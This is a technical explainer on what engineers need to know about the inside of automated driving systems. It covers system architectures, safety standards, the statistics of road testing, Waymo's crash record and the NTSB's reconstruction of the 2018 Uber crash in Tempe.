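# Explainability requirements for engineers of safety-critical automated driving systems

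## Automated driving systems and the engineers who must understand them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without a human controlling the vehicle, in the conditions the system is designed for. Engineers call those conditions, such as the roads, weather and speeds, the operational design domain. SAE International, a standards body, grades vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation anywhere). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) summarises this scale. A robotaxi that drives itself within a fixed part of a city is at Level 4. Cars that steer and brake themselves while a driver supervises do not have automated driving systems under this definition, though they often use the same kind of software.

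In engineering, an explanation is information about why the system behaved as it did, in a form that a given person can use for a given task. An explainability requirement states, in a checkable way, what that person must be able to find out. Both depend on who is asking. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that no detailed, easily reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system exists, and recommends that designers gather requirements from every group with a stake in the system.

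In a hypothetical failure, a driverless car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour at dusk when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The car stops a metre from her, but it started braking a second late. It travels eleven metres in a second at that speed, so it should have stopped about twelve metres from her. How easily an engineer can find out what caused the delay depends on how the company built the system.

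### Modular systems

The older design, the modular system, is split into parts, and engineers can record what each part sends to the others. The table lists the parts in the order given in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) and adds what engineers could learn at each one from a recording of the late stop.

| Part | What it produces | What a recording of the late stop could reveal |
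|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, laser (lidar) and radar returns, wheel speeds, satellite position | The first image in which the pedestrian is visible |
| Localisation | The car's position and heading on a map | Whether the car was where the software placed it |
| Perception | A list of objects with type, position and speed, and the area free to drive in | When she entered the list, and under what label |
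| Prediction | Likely movements of other road users over the next few seconds | Whether the forecast had her crossing or waiting |
| Planning | A path and speed for the car | When the plan first included a stop |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Any delay between the planned stop and the brake command |

An engineer reads down the last column to find the first wrong value. If the woman is visible in the images immediately but enters the object list 0.9 seconds later, most of the delay arose in perception. This narrows the search but doesn't fully explain the delay, because the perception part usually contains its own neural network, and the recording contains that network's output but not the reasons for it.

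Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to work this way because it was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla dropped the approach anyway because, Elluswamy said, human values had proved very difficult to write down as code. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers tune each part to its own measure of success, which may have little to do with good driving, and that each hand-over between parts loses information from the sensor data.

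### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a model as coupling perception, prediction and planning in a single internal representation, whereas a modular system isolates them. In the most common form of training, engineers feed the network recordings of human driving, measure the gap between its output and what the driver did, and adjust all the stages together to shrink that gap. The middle layers pass each other long lists of numbers. Nobody specifies what these numbers should represent, so none of them has to stand for a concept such as "pedestrian".

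The purest version turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands, which gives engineers very little to inspect. A recording of the late stop would show that the brake command came late, which was already known. Most recent models output a planned path instead. Guan and colleagues consider this easier to inspect, because engineers can check a path for collisions, comfort and departures from the road before the car follows it. A sequence of recorded paths would also show when the plan first included a stop.

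Engineers often train a network to produce object lists or maps of occupied space alongside the path, because the extra task improves what the network learns. Guan and colleagues distinguish outputs that engineers remove before deployment from those that remain visible while the car drives. Only the second kind can help someone investigate a failure on the road, though producing it may add processing time. The planning stage may also compute the path from the unlabelled numbers as well as the object list, so a correct list doesn't prove that the planning stage used it.

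Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed mixture of this kind. The robotaxi company trains its model end to end, but the model still outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks the planned paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects purely end-to-end systems on the ground that it is hard to understand how they make decisions. Waymo is not a neutral judge, because it has rivals that have moved closer to such systems. But university researchers reach much the same view in the Guan survey. They warn that failures of jointly trained models can be harder to debug, and that a network may come to rely on shortcuts such as the car's own motion or its route while making too little use of the camera images.

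### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text and a planned path. The text, known as a reasoning trace, gives reasons for the path in ordinary language. The chip maker NVIDIA presented a prominent example in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the model runs, based on the released code.

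The inputs are the four most recent images from each of four cameras, a short text prompt and a record of the car's movement over the past 1.6 seconds. The first network turns the images into numbers. The second, a language model, generates the reasoning trace piece by piece. The third starts from a random sequence of driving actions and refines it ten times. The result is 64 pairs (*a*, *κ*), one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, where *a* is the car's acceleration and *κ* is the curvature of its path. A simple formula for vehicle motion converts the pairs into positions on the road.

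An engineer can therefore record the images, the trace, the 64 pairs and the path. It is harder to record what passes from the language model to the third network. Jeon and colleagues found no separate interface there; the third network takes over the language model's stored intermediate results. As *VLADriveBench* (2026) points out, the third network also has direct access to the image features, so the path need not depend on the text at all. In the dusk case, the trace might read "slow for the pedestrian ahead" while the path continued at full speed, and researchers have begun to measure how often the trace and path disagree. Both the text and the starting sequence involve random draws, so a second run on the same images can yield a different trace and path unless the engineer fixes the random seed.

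NVIDIA's later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, offers more to inspect. It can output the intended manoeuvre ("yield", "stop") and answer questions about the scene with boxes drawn around the relevant objects. NVIDIA recommends comparing the trace with the path to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. But NVIDIA explains elsewhere that the 34-billion-parameter model is for development work in the cloud, where companies use it to train smaller models that run in the vehicle. If the late stop happened in a car running a smaller model, the engineer has to show that the two models behave alike before relying on the large model's trace.

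### Three engineers and one late stop

Early work on explanations for automated vehicles did not divide engineers very finely. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, sorted the people who might want explanations into three classes. Class A contained end users, including passengers, pedestrians and other people on the road; Class B contained developers and repair technicians; and Class C contained regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The survey correctly notes that developers want fine technical detail, while lay users may be content with something simpler. The classes are still useful for distinguishing passengers from regulators, but Class B groups the people who write planning software with mechanics and does not mention anyone who sets safety limits or tests against them.

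Sorting engineers by the question they must answer works better. These roles need not be separate jobs. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies. One company had at most ten employees, and in a firm that small the same person may have to answer all three questions.

The safety engineer starts from one late stop and asks which conditions lead to harm and what limit to set. The cause may have been the fading light, the pedestrian's dark coat, the low sun behind her, or some combination. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that sets off a weakness of the system and can lead to hazardous behaviour, and the search for such conditions is a large part of what safety standards require. The remedy depends on which condition is responsible. If poor light is to blame, the company can exclude dusk from the operational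 design domain until the system improves. If the cause is low contrast between clothing and background, a ban on dusk driving would not fix the problem on tree-shaded streets. The engineer might set a limit that braking must begin within half a second of a pedestrian stepping into the road, but no explanation of the system can show that half a second is safe enough. A system analyst told Song and colleagues that this top-level question remains difficult to resolve, and it may involve ethical and legal judgment as well as engineering.

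The verification engineer asks whether the system meets that limit, and for the right reason. Checking the limit means measuring the system against a requirement fixed in advance, which is how one engineering manager in the interviews described the work. Checking the reason requires an explanation of why the system acted as it did. Suppose a car brakes in time on all fifty runs on a test track at dusk, with a dummy that always emerges from behind the same white van. If the network has learned to use the van as its cue for braking, those runs don't show that the car will brake on a street without a van. Another interviewee warned that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it for the vehicle's computer, so the verification engineer must also examine the compressed version.

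The developer asks what to change after a failure. The late brake command is a symptom, and the root cause is the defect whose removal would have prevented the failure. It may lie several steps earlier, for example in a rule that an object must appear in several images before it enters the list, or in a shortage of dusk scenes in the training data. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often spread across several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file. An end-to-end model may have no faulty line of code, and the repair may be new training data or a stricter onboard check. A tester in the Song interviews also described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and none of the nine interviewees had a general solution.

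The explanation "the car braked late because it detected the pedestrian late in poor light" might satisfy a passenger. A safety engineer also needs to know the light level at which detection starts to fail, a verification engineer needs to know whether the last test passed for a sound reason, and a developer needs to know which part of the system to examine.

### What passengers want

Passengers mostly want to know whether they are safe and whether the car has understood the road. More detail does not always help. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 39 people took three simulated rides of about four minutes each, with spoken explanations. On one ride the explanations were vague enough ("vehicle", "road user") to hide any perception errors. On the other two they were specific and revealed errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist,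 in 5 per cent of cases on one ride and 50 per cent on the other. Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 2.8 for both the vague ride and the ride with few errors, and 3.9 for the ride with many.

The researchers had scripted the errors so that they never affected the driving, but hearing about them still raised passengers' anxiety. A developer would want that same list of mislabelled pedestrians because, as Omeiza and colleagues note, exposing such flaws helps developers improve accuracy. An explanation that works well for passengers may therefore omit the information an engineer needs.

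### Kinds of explanation

A plausible explanation sounds right to the person who receives it, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the behaviour. An unfaithful explanation can lead engineers to fix the wrong component. For example, if a developer accepts a plausible explanation that dusk caused the behaviour, when the real cause was a delay in the brake controller, they gather thousands of dusk recordings and retrain the network, but the fault remains in the car.

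Omeiza and Kunze explain in *2.8 Explainability* that researchers test faithfulness with measurements, for instance by altering the input and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies, and test plausibility by asking people. They add that work on autonomous driving has mostly relied on asking people, so much of the literature reports how people received explanations but not whether the explanations were correct. Training data can add to this problem. Some systems generate their explanations with a network trained on driving videos that people have annotated with reasons. Most of these datasets contain footage of the road but nothing from inside the vehicle's software, so Omeiza and colleagues doubted in their 2021 survey that explanations built on them would be very faithful to the vehicle.

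Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the car began braking at a particular moment and not a second earlier. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as how it responds to pedestrians at all levels of light. The developer usually begins with local explanations because each failure is a single event. The safety engineer needs something closer to a global explanation to set a limit, because even after a hundred stops have been explained separately, the next one may have a different cause. The same survey found in 2021 that global explanations were rare in the driving literature, as were answers to "what if" questions.

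The last distinction is between explanations added to a finished model and systems designed to be readable from the start. A heat map that marks influential regions of a camera image is an added explanation. The object list of a modular system and a decision tree whose branches a person can follow are readable by design. An added method leaves the driving model unchanged but may misdescribe it. A readable design avoids that risk only in its readable parts, which don't include any neural network inside it. Reasoning traces fit neither category well. They are built in, because the driving model produces them as it drives, but the model can choose a path without relying on the text. An engineer therefore has to check a trace as sceptically as any explanation added afterwards.

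## What test driving cannot show and what safety standards ask for

To prove its cars safe by test driving alone, without studying what happens inside them, a company would have to drive them an enormous distance, because deaths per mile are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation.

If a car has the same small chance *r* of a death in every mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʳⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is no higher than *r*, *n* must be large enough that a car with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving so far without a death. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without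 a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The rate for the whole of 2025 was 1.10 (NHTSA, 2026), which gives 272 million miles. Driverless Future argues that such calculations should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, and arrives at 291 million miles using the figures of its day. All of these estimates are still in the hundreds of millions of miles.

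These distances are minimums. A single death raises the required distance from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, or 465 million miles at the latest rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, that a car's death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

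The calculation also assumes that *r* stays fixed, so it applies to only one version of the software. An update may raise or lower the rate, and miles driven before the update can't show which. Those miles still have some value, but they count in full only if nothing relevant has changed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argued that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle beforehand, and that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

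To carry evidence over from an old version, an engineer needs reason to believe that the new version behaves the same way where it matters. In a modular system, the engineer may be able to show that only the path planner changed. Retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour anywhere, so it is harder to show that the old evidence still applies. If the evidence can't be carried over, a fleet driving five million miles a week would need more than a year on one unchanged release to reach 294 million miles.

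### What Waymo's record establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, according to Waymo. The company estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77, which makes its own rate 82 per cent lower. Waymo raised the human figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and an error in that adjustment would distort the comparison. But it made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its rate for those was also 82 per cent lower.

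The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result by a different method. Its researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

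Some people think that results like these should decide whether the cars are acceptable, regardless of what engineers can explain. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) presented a neurosurgeon's analysis of earlier Waymo data as a public health case for the technology. On this view, demanding better explanations leads to avoidable injuries if it delays deployment.

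The argument is strong where it applies. Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Banning the cars from the streets where they drive because nobody can explain every braking decision would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

The record helps engineers less with other decisions. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. Engineers also can't simply put its total mileage into the 3/*r* formula, which assumes no deaths, unchanged software and a human death rate for the same kind of road. The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow, and pools the software releases. Other companies can't rely on the result either, because *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind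 the figures above, limits its conclusions to the vehicles it covered. Waymo itself decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, with the help of a safety case and not from this record. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

An average can also hide rare situations. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the estimate for human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The rear-end figure itself combines two situations. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

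An average could hide the late stop at dusk in the same way. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Suppose three of the seven had involved pedestrians in dark coats at dusk. The cars would have a fault that was likely to injure more people, but the average would still show 93 per cent fewer of these crashes. To find the fault, an engineer would have to examine how the system handled those three pedestrians.

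### What the standards require

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road tests with simulation, staged scenarios and other methods. Safety standards set out what this additional evidence should cover. The table below lists three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), along with AMLAS, a guide to machine-learning safety from the University of York, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. All five are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Within a standard, normative clauses state what a company must do to claim conformity, while informative passages only give advice.

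| Document | Subject | What engineers must show about the inside of the system | Force | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Which faults could cause a hazard, and how the design prevents or contains them | Normative requirements | The whole development cycle, starting with hazard analysis |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a malfunction | Which weaknesses exist in the specification, sensors or algorithms, and which conditions activate them | Normative requirements, but only a recommendation to analyse interpretability | Hazard analysis, design, testing and operation |
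| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Possible AI errors, the faults and weaknesses behind them, and gaps in the training data | Normative safety analysis, with further advice in informative annexes | AI requirements, data, testing and operation |
| AMLAS (2021) | Machine-learning components | How the safety requirements, data, model and tests support one another | Guidance | Six stages, from scoping to deployment |
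| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | Why the evidence, including evidence about machine learning, supports each safety claim | Requirements for the safety case | The product's whole life |

ISO 26262 applies when a fault makes the car depart from its specified behaviour. It would have applied in the dusk case if a loose connector had interrupted the camera images or a programming error had delayed the brake command. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual procedure for standards of this family. Engineers identify dangerous situations and assess the risk in each. For random hardware faults, they show that the probability of failure stays below a permitted maximum.

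A neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat even when no part is broken and every calculation runs as programmed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover such weaknesses in AI components, but ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

ISO 21448 calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that they may be gaps in the requirements or technical limits of the system. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead on a curve, which the radar detects late.

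One condition can expose weaknesses in two parts of the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) considers sheets of ice on top of a lorry. The sensors of the car behind may not detect the ice while it is still on the roof, so the car doesn't increase its distance. If the ice falls, the planner may carry out a badly specified evasive manoeuvre. Better sensors would fix only the first problem, so an engineer can't work out what to repair just from knowing that ice is dangerous.

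Engineers search for triggering conditions by varying the parameters of the operational design domain. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database for this purpose that branches from broad categories, such as environmental conditions, to specific ones, such as heavy snow.

Knowing the conditions makes the mileage problem more manageable. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing steps out at dusk once in every 100,000 miles. Road testing would take 30 million miles to produce 300 such encounters, but engineers can stage them on a test track or in a simulator. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such encounters. However, engineers can stage only the conditions they know about, and 300 near-copies of one encounter would be much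 weaker evidence than 300 varied encounters.

Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448 also recommends analysing whether machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. A company can make the result a pass-or-fail criterion in its tests. Such an analysis might reveal that a network brakes in response to the white van rather than the test dummy.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses when an industry needs guidance quickly. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2024). According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 can still cover, then assign safety requirements to the AI system and follow ISO/PAS 8800 for that system.

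*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) examines which clauses of the standard call for some kind of explanation. One normative requirement is that the safety analysis identify AI errors and the faults or insufficiencies behind them. Other clauses cover gaps in the training data, and later ones cover monitoring and updates to the safety case after the vehicle is on the road. Explainability itself appears in an annex, as one of the properties of an AI system that affect safety. The standard lists causal networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, but Priyadershi and colleagues point out that safety standards describe the required outcome and leave the method open. An engineer must therefore find out what can go wrong inside the network and justify the method used to do so.

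*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that engineers do not have such targets for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. A team could therefore meet every target for its pedestrian detector without knowing whether meeting them makes the car safe enough.

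AMLAS arranges the evidence in the order a team develops a model: scope, safety requirements, data, model development, verification and deployment. If a network must detect pedestrians at dusk, for example, its developers should be able to show dusk scenes in the training data and tests on dusk scenes that were not in it. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the deployment stage as covering both monitoring on the road and investigation after an incident.

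UL 4600 centers on a safety case for the whole vehicle and does not prescribe a design or an explanation method. A developer who claims that the car brakes in time for pedestrians has to argue that the test results support this claim, which is harder if the van might have triggered the braking.

### The chain from dusk to a late stop

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a failure as a chain of causes and effects. An AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which produces an AI error. The error can then spread through the AI system until the vehicle behaves hazardously. In the late stop at dusk, the chain might look like this:

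1. The triggering condition is a combination of fading light, a dark coat and a dark background.
2. It activates an insufficiency in the perception network, which has seen too few low-contrast pedestrians in training and gives them low confidence scores.
3. The resulting AI error is a gap of 0.9 seconds in which the woman is visible in the camera images but missing from the object list.
4. The error spreads. The prediction part has no pedestrian to make a forecast for, so the planner keeps the car at 40 kilometres an hour.
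5. The hazardous behaviour is that the car brakes late. It still stops a metre from her, but if she had stepped out two metres closer it would have hit her.

An engineer can check each of these statements separately. Recordings can show that the woman was missing from the object list and that nothing in the planner's input required the car to slow down. To test the triggering condition, the engineer can replay the scene with a lighter coat and see whether the delay disappears. The insufficiency is harder to establish because low confidence scores might come from a shortage of training scenes or from compressing the network to fit the vehicle's computer, and these causes need different repairs.

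When an end-to-end model has no object list, engineers have no recorded value that they can identify as the error. The normative clauses still require them to identify possible AI errors, so they need another way to examine the model's internals.

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, scored common explanation methods against the standards and concluded that a ranking of influential inputs cannot supply this chain, because it does not show what caused what. Their conclusion depends partly on reading "cause" as something an engineer could establish by intervening and observing the effect, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. Even on a looser reading, an engineer who saw light level ranked as the most important input could not tell from the ranking whether the delay began in perception or in planning.

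### Using internal knowledge to set limits

Engineers also need to understand the internals to write the limits they later test against. In the dusk example, the team might divide the half-second braking limit into targets of 0.3 seconds for perception, 0.1 for planning and 0.1 for control. This is a small version of the conversion that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes. To do it, the team has to know how long each component takes and under what conditions it slows down. If perception sometimes takes 0.9 seconds, no improvement to the planner can bring the car within the limit.

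The same knowledge helps to define the operational design domain. Suppose tests show that detection takes less than 0.3 seconds unless the contrast between coat and background falls below a certain level, when it takes 0.9 seconds. The company could exclude places and times where contrast often falls that low, or make the car drive more slowly there. In 0.9 seconds, a car travels ten metres at 40 kilometres an hour, but only about six metres at 25. Crash statistics might have shown that dusk was dangerous, but not the contrast at which detection starts to fail.

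Any such limit also needs a plan for when the car goes outside it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the requirements should include an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces the car out of its operational design domain at short notice. A driverless car that enters deep shade under a railway bridge cannot hand control to a driver, so it needs an internal signal that detection is getting worse, early enough for it to slow down.

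Experience on the road should then change the requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from several sources, including insufficiencies that engineers discover during operation. After the late stop, the company could add a maximum detection time for low-contrast pedestrians and require the next release to meet it. A developer could satisfy a simpler requirement, such as "brake earlier at dusk", by making the car brake for every shadow.

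Standards committees can use the same findings. If several companies found that clothing contrast predicted late detection better than light level did, the ISO 21448 committee could add it to the taxonomy of triggering conditions in the standard's annex, and later developers would not have to learn this from their own near misses. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026, so engineers can now contribute what they have learned about AI failures.

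Kalra and Paddock recommended that governments write regulations in a similar way, using pilot studies to gather evidence and scheduled reviews to revise the rules. This approach depends on what companies disclose. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive, and IIHS concluded that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

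## Recordings of internal signals and the search for a fault

A useful recording from a modular system contains the raw sensor data and the timestamped messages between the parts, which carry the detected objects and their tracks (each object's successive positions), predictions, planned paths, and steering and brake commands. It also contains changes of state, such as a switch from automated to manual driving, and the exact software version and settings. Without the version, an engineer might replay a failure on a newer release that no longer has the fault.

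### Working back from a failure

In the late stop at dusk, the engineer knows only that the car braked a second late. The search for the defect has five steps:

1. Fix the time window. The time on a fault report may be several minutes late, as *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* warns of driverless mining trucks, so the engineer looks in the recording for the last normal moment and the first sign of trouble.
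2. Compare each part's output with the truth. A simulator supplies the true position of every object. On a real road somebody has to work it out afterwards, for example by marking the woman by hand in every image.
3. Find the first departure from the truth. In the dusk case, this is the 0.9-second gap in the object list, because the later errors follow from it.
4. Replay the scene with one element changed, such as the woman's coat. If the engineer instead adds her to the object list at the right moment and the car brakes in time, the planner and the brakes are probably sound.
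5. Locate the code, setting or training data responsible.

The replay can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop replay, the engineer feeds the recorded sensor data to the software and observes its output. The output doesn't change the recording, so if a new version brakes earlier, the next images still show the road from where the original car was. Such a replay can show when the software would have started to brake, but not reliably what would have happened afterwards. In a closed-loop replay, a simulator moves the car according to the software's commands and generates new sensor data to match. The engineer can then follow the scene to its end, but the images are artificial.

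### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) built a timeline from the car's recordings. The table condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

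| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
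| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
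| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To predict an object's path, the software combined its tracking history with a goal typical of its class. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the woman's class changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as an object with no past movement, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

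Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for that second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake to the permitted limit only if this could still prevent the collision. In this case it could not, so the car sounded its alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

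Estimates based on the recorded speeds suggest that the failure to predict the woman's path was a more serious fault than the suppression. Within Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began, so it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph even with the hardest braking permitted. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped if the software had predicted that she would walk into its lane.

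Several findings depended on internal records. The radar record shows that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. She becomes visible in the forward-camera video only about two seconds before impact, so the video alone suggests that darkness hid her until it was too late. The planning record shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction when its speed dropped slightly from 1.5 seconds before impact. From the speed record alone, it could seem to have been responding to her. Video and speed alone also could not have revealed the changing classifications, the lost tracking history or the suppressed braking. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

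Internal signals showed how the software failed, but they couldn't establish who should have prevented the death. Other evidence included footage from an inward-facing camera, which showed that the operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

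The investigators also depended on Uber for the data. They compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. But those modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and did not hold Uber's classifications, the most informative part of the record, so the investigators could not check those in the same way.

Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash on software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version correctly classified the woman at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and no longer suppressed braking. It also contained other changes, so engineers can't tell from the replay which change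 made the difference.

### What researchers know about bugs and debugging

Most of the public evidence on faults in driving software comes from open-source projects. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 code changes in two such projects, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They found 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of affected component. Wrong settings and wrongly implemented algorithms caused a large share of the bugs, and failures often occurred in the planning component. Repairing an implementation error changed 104 lines of code on average, so a tool that finds one faulty line may have found only a small part of what needs fixing.

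A later study of the same two systems, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), linked many different symptoms to bugs that were fixed by correcting the flow of data within the software. An engineer who finds a wrong value therefore often has to trace where it came from. The mix of bugs also depends on the product. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, in which the largest group, 31 per cent, concerned the interface with particular car models.

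These studies show how faults are distributed in the source code of modular systems but provide much less information about faults that come from training data.

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for research on what engineers do after a test fails. They searched a large scholarly database for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025, and screened the 2,000 of the 6,641 results that the database ranked as most relevant. Two authors independently judged the titles, then the abstracts and the full papers, and the other two checked the rejected papers. Only 15 papers were about debugging, and two of those were surveys of bugs, including the one by Garcia and colleagues.

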